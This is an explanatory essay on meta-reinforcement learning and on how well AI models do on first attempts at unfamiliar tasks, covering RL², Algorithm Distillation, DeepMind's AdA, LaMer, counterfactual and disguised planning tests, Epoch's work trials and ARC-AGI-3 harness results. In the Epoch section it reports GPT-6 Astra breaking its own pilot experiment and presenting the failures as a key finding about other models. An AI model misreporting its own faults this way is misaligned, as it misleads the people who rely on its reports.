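*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and a paper by Wang and colleagues introduced the same basic method in the same month. The agent is a recurrent network, whose internal activations carry information from one step to the next. At each step it receives its last action and the resulting reward along with the usual observation. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over many tasks. The weights are then frozen, and only the activations change when the agent meets a new task. The name RL² refers to this use of a slow learning algorithm to produce a fast one. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance, so the network was learning from its rewards within each task.

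On small bandit problems, RL² matched methods that mathematicians had designed for them. With five levers and ten pulls, it earned an average total reward of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method proven optimal for a closely related problem. RL² did worse than the Gittins index with 50 levers and 500 pulls, earning 438.9 compared with 463.7.

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, with two trials per maze, and tested it on separately generated mazes. It found the target on 99.3% of first trials, taking an average of 52.4 steps when it succeeded. On second trials it took 39.1 steps. The agent could act competently on its first attempt because a wrong turn only delayed it, and the second attempt just made it faster.

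In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to choose between two unfamiliar images, one of which always carried a reward. Nothing in the images showed which one it was, so the first choice was a guess that no amount of training could have improved. From the second trial on, the agent always chose correctly.

*Algorithm Distillation* dispenses with reward in training the adaptive model. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran ordinary RL agents on many separate tasks and saved their complete learning histories, from early failures to eventual success. They then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far, by minimizing

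$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\bigl(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\bigr)$$

where $n$ now numbers the tasks and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. This is the log loss that developers use in pretraining. Because the recorded agents kept improving, the model could predict their actions well only by learning how they improved. It could then improve at new tasks with its weights fixed, and it needed less experience to do so than the agents it had imitated.

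For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the actions of experts alone. It did poorly on a bandit task, both on problems like those in training and on different ones. This supports the complaint that polished records do not teach exploration. But the rest of the experiment counts against the view that prediction can never teach it, since Algorithm Distillation is itself trained by prediction. Similarly, Duan and colleagues had found that their network matched the Gittins index once they trained it to imitate that method's choices. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a model's pretraining data contains enough records of people trying things, failing and changing their minds. Such records are common in debugging threads but rare in manuals.

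The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learns by imitation, but from different data. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action in a given state from past interactions with the task, which need not come from a good agent. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as one case of a general scheme in which one algorithm gathers the experience and another supplies the actions to imitate. Lee and colleagues found that their model explored when it could interact with the task and was cautious when it had only previously collected data, although they had not explicitly trained it to do either. It also generalized to some tasks outside its training distribution.

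| | Training material | What the model learns to produce | Where exploration comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Its own attempts and their rewards | Actions that raise the block's total reward | Information that pays off later |
| Algorithm Distillation | Other agents' learning histories | The learner's next action | The learners it imitates |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Interactions labeled with the best action | The best action for the task | Doubt about which action is best |

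The two-lever example shows why the last column matters. If the Decision-Pretrained Transformer had learned the odds perfectly, it would give lever B a probability of 0.4, because B is the best lever in 40% of tasks. If it sampled from those probabilities, it would pull B first 40% of the time, however many pulls remained. This is posterior sampling, which here explores too much when there is one pull and too little when there are ten. In the eleven-lever bandit, the same model would never pull the informative lever, because that lever is never the best choice once the task is known. RL² can learn to pull it because its training rewards performance over the whole block.

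*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that agents like RL² can in principle learn the Bayes-adaptive solution, because their history contains everything they need to form the right belief. In practice, they may struggle when exploration takes many steps and looks nothing like the behavior that earns the reward. Many real first attempts require such exploration. For example, reading logs for an hour is nothing like running the command that fixes the server, and an agent that learns by trial and error may rarely happen to do both in the right order.

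### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

These early tasks were tiny. At DeepMind, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues tried meta-RL on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees through a first-person camera. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) had introduced the original XLand, where each task combines a game, a landscape and any other players.

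The new version added "production rules", which govern how objects transform. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The designers could hide some or all of the rules from the player. They also included dead ends, which are rules that use up objects the player needs. The system can generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Bringing the right objects together creates one, while bringing the wrong ones together destroys them. The player cannot see which combination is right.

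AdA learned by RL in blocks of one to six trials, with no text pretraining. It depended on three other components:

- **Memory.** AdA used a transformer that could look back over about 1,800 time steps, enough for six trials of the longest kind. A plain recurrent network, like the one in RL², could not adapt in XLand. Letting such a network look back over its stored activations recovered most of the difference.
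- **Curriculum.** Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything. One method compared AdA with an agent that did nothing, and dropped tasks on which either scored too well or AdA's results barely varied. Another kept an archive of tasks on which AdA's predictions of reward were still poor in the last trial. Both methods clearly beat random selection.
- **Distillation.** For the first four billion steps, a smaller trained agent guided AdA's choices. Without this help, a model with 265 million parameters in its transformer did worse than one with 23 million.

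The single-player version had 353 million parameters in total and was trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Training took about five weeks on 64 chips, including a week for its teacher model.

Bauer and colleagues tested their agents on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with games that had not appeared in training, and on 58 tasks they designed by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. They divided each score by the score of a copy of AdA that had received extra training on the test tasks.

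The single-player AdA improved on over 80% of the generated tasks when given more trials, with an especially large gain between one trial and two. It typically tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated that solution faster. One hundred people also attempted the 30 single-player tasks, after completing 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. AdA improved with extra trials at least as steeply as they did. Because the players reported lag, this comparison of improvement rates is more reliable than a comparison of final scores.

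The first-trial results are much less striking. AdA scored the same on its first trial as a baseline agent trained only on single trials, so training for repeated attempts neither helped nor hurt its first attempt. This does not show that broad practice is useless for first attempts, because the baseline had also practised on a vast range of tasks, and a better curriculum raised first-trial scores as well as later ones. These results suggest that practice on many tasks helps with a first attempt, while practice at trying again helps with the second and later ones.

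AdA also failed to use the number of trials remaining, which a Bayes-adaptive ideal agent would use. It could see this number, yet its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. An ideal agent with eight trials might accept a worse first trial to learn more. Bauer and colleagues suggest that sacrificing the first trial may not help in XLand, or that their training discouraged it by counting the rewards from every trial and discounting later ones.

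On some of the hand-made tasks, success in the first trial depends on luck. In one, only one of three spheres creates the goal object and the player has time to reach only one sphere, so even the best possible agent succeeds on the first trial only a third of the time. Wrong Pair Disappears is more troubling, because the player can make the task unsolvable by experimenting. AdA's early trials sometimes ended that way, and then the world reset. Dead ends in training give an agent some reason to experiment carefully, but each one ruins only one trial in a block of six.

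### Meta-RL for language-model agents

AdA was trained only in XLand. Jiang and colleagues instead applied meta-RL to a pretrained model, the small language model Qwen3-4B, and they believe they were the first to do so for language-model agents. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, then reads it before the next attempt. Its weights do not change between attempts.

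In ordinary RL, the return for an action counts only rewards from the same attempt. LaMer adds the rewards of later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, counting attempts from zero. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets the weight given to later attempts, and at zero the method reduces to ordinary RL. Jiang and colleagues normally set it to 0.6, but 0.9 worked better for MineSweeper. The discount also matters in the two-lever example with three pulls, where B is the better first pull at 0.9 but not at 0.6.

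They compared LaMer with several ordinary RL methods that used the same number of attempts per training update. The table shows the results for LaMer and the strongest of these methods on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and WebShop (a simulated shop).

| | First attempt: ordinary RL | First attempt: LaMer | Within three attempts: ordinary RL | Within three attempts: LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
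| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

With three attempts, LaMer was far ahead of ordinary RL in all three environments. On the first attempt, it was slightly ahead on Sokoban and clearly behind on MineSweeper and WebShop. Sokoban shows the whole board, so an agent gains little from sacrificing an attempt. MineSweeper and WebShop hide information, and what an agent uncovers in a failed attempt helps it with the next. Three environments are too few to prove this pattern, but the two-lever example would lead us to expect it. Ordinary RL would have been the better choice here for a MineSweeper agent that plays each board only once.

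LaMer did better than ordinary RL on less familiar tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of chore in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, and tested them on two others. On cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, against 58.1% for ordinary RL and 42.8% for the model with prompting alone. On finding and placing two objects, the rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. The comparison gives one success rate per chore and does not separate first attempts from later ones. The test chores were also only mildly novel, because the agents had already trained on heating objects and putting them away.

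### Objections and replies

Critics of this view object that meta-RL assumes several trials, whereas a one-shot action allows only one. The results for AdA and LaMer support this objection, since the benefit of training on repeated attempts appeared mainly after the first attempt. But the formal theory does not require several trials. A developer can set $N = 1$ and choose tasks that leave enough time to look around before acting, so that training rewards the agent for a careful first attempt as a whole. AdA's single-trial baseline learned roughly this way, and it did as well as AdA on the first trial.

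The objection that agents adapt only within the range of their training is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits whose two levers were linked, so that a good left lever meant a bad right one. These agents did very well on other linked bandits, but on unlinked ones they did worse than agents trained on unlinked bandits. They had learned a shortcut that works only when the levers are linked. Even the number of trials can fall outside the training range. AdA trained on blocks of up to six trials and stopped improving after 13, until its developers lengthened the training blocks.

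Supporters reply that a wide enough range of training tasks will include most new tasks, or at least most of their parts. Some evidence supports this. When Bauer and colleagues enlarged the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, scores rose, particularly on the tasks that were hardest for AdA. What Wang and colleagues' agents learned on easy linked bandits transferred to harder ones. A language model's pretraining also covers far more than any simulator, so meta-RL only has to teach the model how to use that knowledge. Developers can add variety to the training as well, for example by altering familiar terminal tasks.

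But a large number of tasks is not the same as a wide range. XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks use four shapes, three colors and a handful of relations such as touching, holding and seeing. In one experiment, Bauer and colleagues replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room and kept the number of tasks equal by varying where the objects started. Beyond a certain size, larger models then did worse, whereas with varied landscapes they kept improving. (The two sets of agents also had different teachers, which may explain part of this.)

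A task can even be nominally within the range and still be too unusual. In Spacer Tool, a hand-made task, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which XLand's rules allow but training tasks almost never require. Some human players worked this out, but AdA did not, even after an expert had shown it the solution.

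## The view that new tasks still need their own practice

AdA's failure at Spacer Tool would not surprise the researchers who are most sceptical about first attempts. They think a model that does well on a task it never practised is mostly reusing patterns from tasks it did practise. For example, a request for a limerick about tax law may be new, but the training data already includes both limericks and tax law. The further a task is from the training data, the less the model can reuse, so they expect it to do worse until it practises that task.

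Sceptics need not think that models only copy. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", in which a model given a planning problem produces something like the plans that solved similar problems. The result often works, but a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or adapted a remembered one. Searching the training data would not show which it did, because the data runs to trillions of words and leading developers rarely publish it. Sceptics have therefore relied on tests that alter a familiar task while keeping the reasoning it requires much the same.

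### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires skills. A developer can get almost any level of skill by building knowledge into a system or by giving it enough training data. The program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after learning from about 45,000 years' worth of play against itself. Its victory did not show how well it would play a different game after an afternoon's practice.

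Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation,

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the weight given to the task. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a course of experience that brings the system up to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction compares amounts of information, all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

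- $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is the share of that program that the shortest program for the training examples does not supply.
- $P$ is the share the system already had before training.
- $E$ is the relevant information it received during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.7. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.9, so its fraction is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. The two would tie on a test of skill, although the first was almost three times as efficient. If the best solution to the training examples also solved the test, the generalization difficulty would be zero, and so would both fractions.

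Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Efficiency is also not quite the right measure for a first attempt, since someone who needs a database migrated does not mind how much training data the model needed to learn how. A model with enormous priors could be inefficient by Chollet's definition and still do most unfamiliar jobs well. His argument does show, however, that we cannot infer from a high score how a model will do on a task unlike those in the test.

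A good test score can be badly misleading. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool, much simpler than a foundation model, that looked accurate when its maker validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A foundation model's benchmark score can mislead in the same way if the answers have leaked into the model's training data.

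Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make such shortcuts difficult. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering one solution should not help much with the next. Language models did very poorly on ARC until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% using six samples per puzzle and 87.5% using 1,024. OpenAI had included some of ARC's public puzzles in o3's training, which exposed it to the format but not to the rules of the hidden puzzles. OpenAI quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's finding that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, beat a human baseline for efficient action on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC.

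### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base 9 has no digit 9, and the numeral 10 stands for nine. To add 27 and 62, a model has to add 7 and 2, write 0 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and the carried 1, and again write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. A model that reproduces the familiar sum will answer 89, which is not a valid numeral in base 9.

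Their 11 tasks also included predicting what a program prints in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judging whether chess openings are legal when knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. Each task changes an assumption but keeps the general procedure the same. To check that a model had understood the change, the researchers asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes next in the new base.

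GPT-4 and the other models usually kept some ability on the altered tasks, but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. GPT-4 was almost perfect at base-10 addition but much less accurate in base 9. The models also tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. A general method of addition would work equally well in every base, so this pattern suggests that the models' accuracy depended partly on how often they had seen each one. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

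*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar dependence. GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps were the same in both cases, so GPT-4 must have been partly guessing from what people usually write.

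In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones, and needed less reasoning for the likely ones. Broad practice at reasoning had reduced the model's dependence on familiar patterns but had not eliminated it.

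### Disguising the names

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) kept a task's rules but altered its wording, whereas Wu and colleagues altered the rules. They used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to form the required stacks. The hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

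In the disguised version, "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt still includes every condition and effect, so replacing the words one by one turns any valid plan for the ordinary version into one for the disguised version. Conventional planning software doesn't use the meanings of the names, so both versions are equally easy for it.

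Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the 600 disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the same problems to newer models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, and o1-preview did far better on both versions.

| Model, with no worked example | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
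| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Llama and GPT-4 fit the sceptics' account very well. Llama solved most of the ordinary problems but almost none without the familiar words. The result for o1-preview is harder for them to explain. Its success rate fell by a little under half, a large drop for a change of vocabulary, but it still solved 317 problems that made no sense as English. With random strings of characters as names, it solved 224.

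It also had weaknesses that the disguise did not cause. Its success rate fell to about 24% on larger problems with ordinary names, which needed plans of at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave it 100 problems that had no solution, it recognized only 27 as impossible and offered a full but invalid plan for 54. A high score on solvable problems does not show that an agent can notice when no safe plan exists, which it needs to do before taking an irreversible action.

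The gap has since narrowed. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three newer models on problems from an international planning competition. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. With disguised names, all three models did worse, but the drop was smaller than researchers had found in earlier models. These results make it hard to argue that models can only retrieve plans. They still support a weaker claim, that an unfamiliar description makes a model less reliable even when the model has all the information it needs.

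Addition in base 9 is trivial compared with the research-level mathematics that GPT-6 Astra can do, so sceptics need other evidence about current models.

### Work that a program cannot grade

People who hold this view now look mainly to open-ended work for evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a research question was worth asking. In their evaluation, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from another test.

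Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. But the chasm is what one would predict if competence depends on practice. Automatic checks make it practical to score millions of RL attempts in mathematics and programming, while open-ended work needs human judges, who are slow and often disagree. Models therefore get far more practice in mathematics and programming than in open-ended work.

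The research group Epoch AI has measured the difference on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test's first full round, published in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help, so these were strictly first attempts.

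In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, and that their output on every task would still have needed revision or rejection. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. For another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

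*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models, whose work Epoch's staff graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

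A model can average about 82% without completing any task to standard, because a task has to meet all its requirements. If a task had ten requirements, and a model met each with an independent probability of 0.82, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need a probability of about 0.93 for each. Real requirements are not independent, and some are harder than others, but the example shows how work can be mostly good and still unusable without a person to correct it.

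Hong also found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent that overrates its draft is unlikely to correct it before handing it over.

The claim that no task reached the standard leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain.

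The larger difficulty is that open-endedness and novelty are different properties. Designing a chart in a house style is open-ended but routine, and Epoch's models had examples to copy. An unsolved problem in mathematics is new to everyone, yet a program can check a proposed proof.

| | A program can check the result | A person has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task | Coding and data analysis: the best models' strongest area at Epoch | A chart in a house style: cluttered, despite many examples |
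| New problem | Open problems in mathematics: AI has solved several | A pilot experiment: a fault in the setup reported as a finding |

In these cases, success depends more on whether a program can check the result than on whether the problem is new. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a model can make many attempts at a proof and had only one at each of Epoch's tasks. The models had practised on other mathematical problems, not on the unsolved ones, and what they learned carried over. Sceptics can still say that checkable tasks are simply the ones models have practised, but supporters of broad RL would predict this transfer, so the gap supports their view at least as well as the claim that each new task needs its own practice.

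### Beginners and overtaken tests

Defenders of the models point out that human beginners also fail at such tasks. Most new employees would get their first chart or research report back with corrections. The designer who did better than Fable 5.1 worked at Epoch and presumably knew its style from experience. Wu and colleagues made the same point about their own tests, noting that a chess player would also make mistakes at first if the knights and bishops swapped places. But they thought a person with enough time could work out the right answer.

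This reply is fair to the models, but it supports much of the sceptics' point. If people also need practice before they do a new job well, practice matters, and it is normal for a model to fail on its first attempt. The reply also does not solve the problem of one-shot actions.

Some results suggest that open-ended work does not always require such corrections. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for readers of Mollick's newsletter. With no further feedback, it produced a video with a twist ending that Mollick judged about as good as a human expert's work. This was a single request and Mollick was the only judge, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch's graded tasks. Mollick also found that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

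A more serious problem for the sceptics is that their predictions have held up poorly. Models now largely succeed at ARC, arithmetic in unusual bases and ordinary Blocksworld, and even at Epoch's basic chart. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best model gained about 17 points within a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

Sceptics answer that a test stops being new once researchers publish it. Developers can train on the published problems or generate thousands of similar ones, so a later model may succeed because it has had the practice that sceptics say it needs. This is plausible, and Hong and colleagues agree that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. But it cannot be the whole explanation if models also succeed on tests too recent for them to have practised. If sceptics attribute every success to hidden practice without checking, no result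 could refute their view.

Epoch's researchers ran this kind of check with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. Because the internet is full of advice about the game, the researchers also tested models on its sequel, which came out in 2026.

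| Hardest difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 17% | 85% |
| Sequel | 35% | about 95% |

Astra scored higher on the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher score does not mean that it played better. Still, if its skill had come mainly from remembered advice, it should have fallen further behind people on the sequel, and instead the gap narrowed from 68 points to 60. The two games are similar, which limits how much this shows about really unfamiliar ones. The top human players also did not reach their level on their first run.

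## How models do when the rules are unknown or have changed

A model that has read about Slay the Spire has a rough idea of what to do in the sequel. Two other tests from 2026 give models less help from prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a game without telling it the rules or the aim. AGNI gives an agent an ordinary job at a computer terminal after secretly changing something the usual method depends on. The best models now get almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3, but every model tested on AGNI did clearly worse after the change.

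### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 games, which an in-house studio made for it. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses an action. Each game offers at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to format its replies.

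The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", so a player can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bump into each other. They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

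Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on a hidden set of 55 and keeps another 55 for a prize competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation made them different because the hidden sets of its earlier grid puzzles had resembled the published ones. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer really new. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC puzzles' color code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test.

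Ten members of the public tried each candidate game once, without instructions and with about 20 minutes to play. A game could qualify if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore says people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean most people can solve each one.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

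$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The value of $h$ is roughly the median among people who finished that level, so it excludes those who got stuck. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. The foundation stops the run beyond that point. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions on those levels, it would have scored 10%.

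The score counts moves made to explore the same as moves made to win, but it doesn't count thinking between moves, so players score higher if they learn a lot from a few moves. The weighting also makes the score depend mostly on levels that the player reaches after practising on easier ones. Although the game as a whole is a first attempt, much of what it tests is how fast the player learns during that attempt.

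### From under 1% to almost 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the figures the foundation released on December 4 for newer models.

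| Model | Month of release or test | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

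(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores that does not name the harness. The list's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their scores with provider features, so this one is probably of the same kind.)

Smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which ARC Prize listed in November, solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on the puzzles and 2.82% on the games. The puzzles come with examples, whereas in the games a player has to produce examples by acting. Supporters of broad RL would expect this difference, but a harness that limits memory could also have lowered the game scores.

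Specialized systems have also improved. In August 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview with three hidden games, scoring 12.58%. Its system used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it worked largely by trying as many actions as it could. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

### Why memory matters so much

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights under both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from the harness.

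OpenAI had looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with "compaction", which summarizes a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

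The foundation replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that companies are compared fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the foundation was publishing both kinds of result. The harness mattered more than how long the model thought. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when it had OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above the same model's best result with the standard harness. The article also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large change for two months.

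The standard harness gives a fairer ranking of models from different companies, but the result with full memory is more informative about first attempts. An agent can keep what it learns about a new game only in its context, so if the harness deletes its reasoning after each move, it has to work out the game again from a list of its past actions. The memory features give no hints about the games, and companies use the same features in their products.

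The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for these games using three of the public ones, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses mostly encode the engineers' knowledge of games they have seen.

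Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got further with a more general method. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness. Some of the game scores behind that result are the better of two attempts, because Schema used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80. Still, such a large rise without further training suggests that Sol could already work out most of these rules, but needed a procedure for recording and checking its ideas.

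### How earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows what happened without such a procedure. The foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model identified what a single action did but not what the action was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the bucket in paint. It never connected the two actions, and it scored zero.

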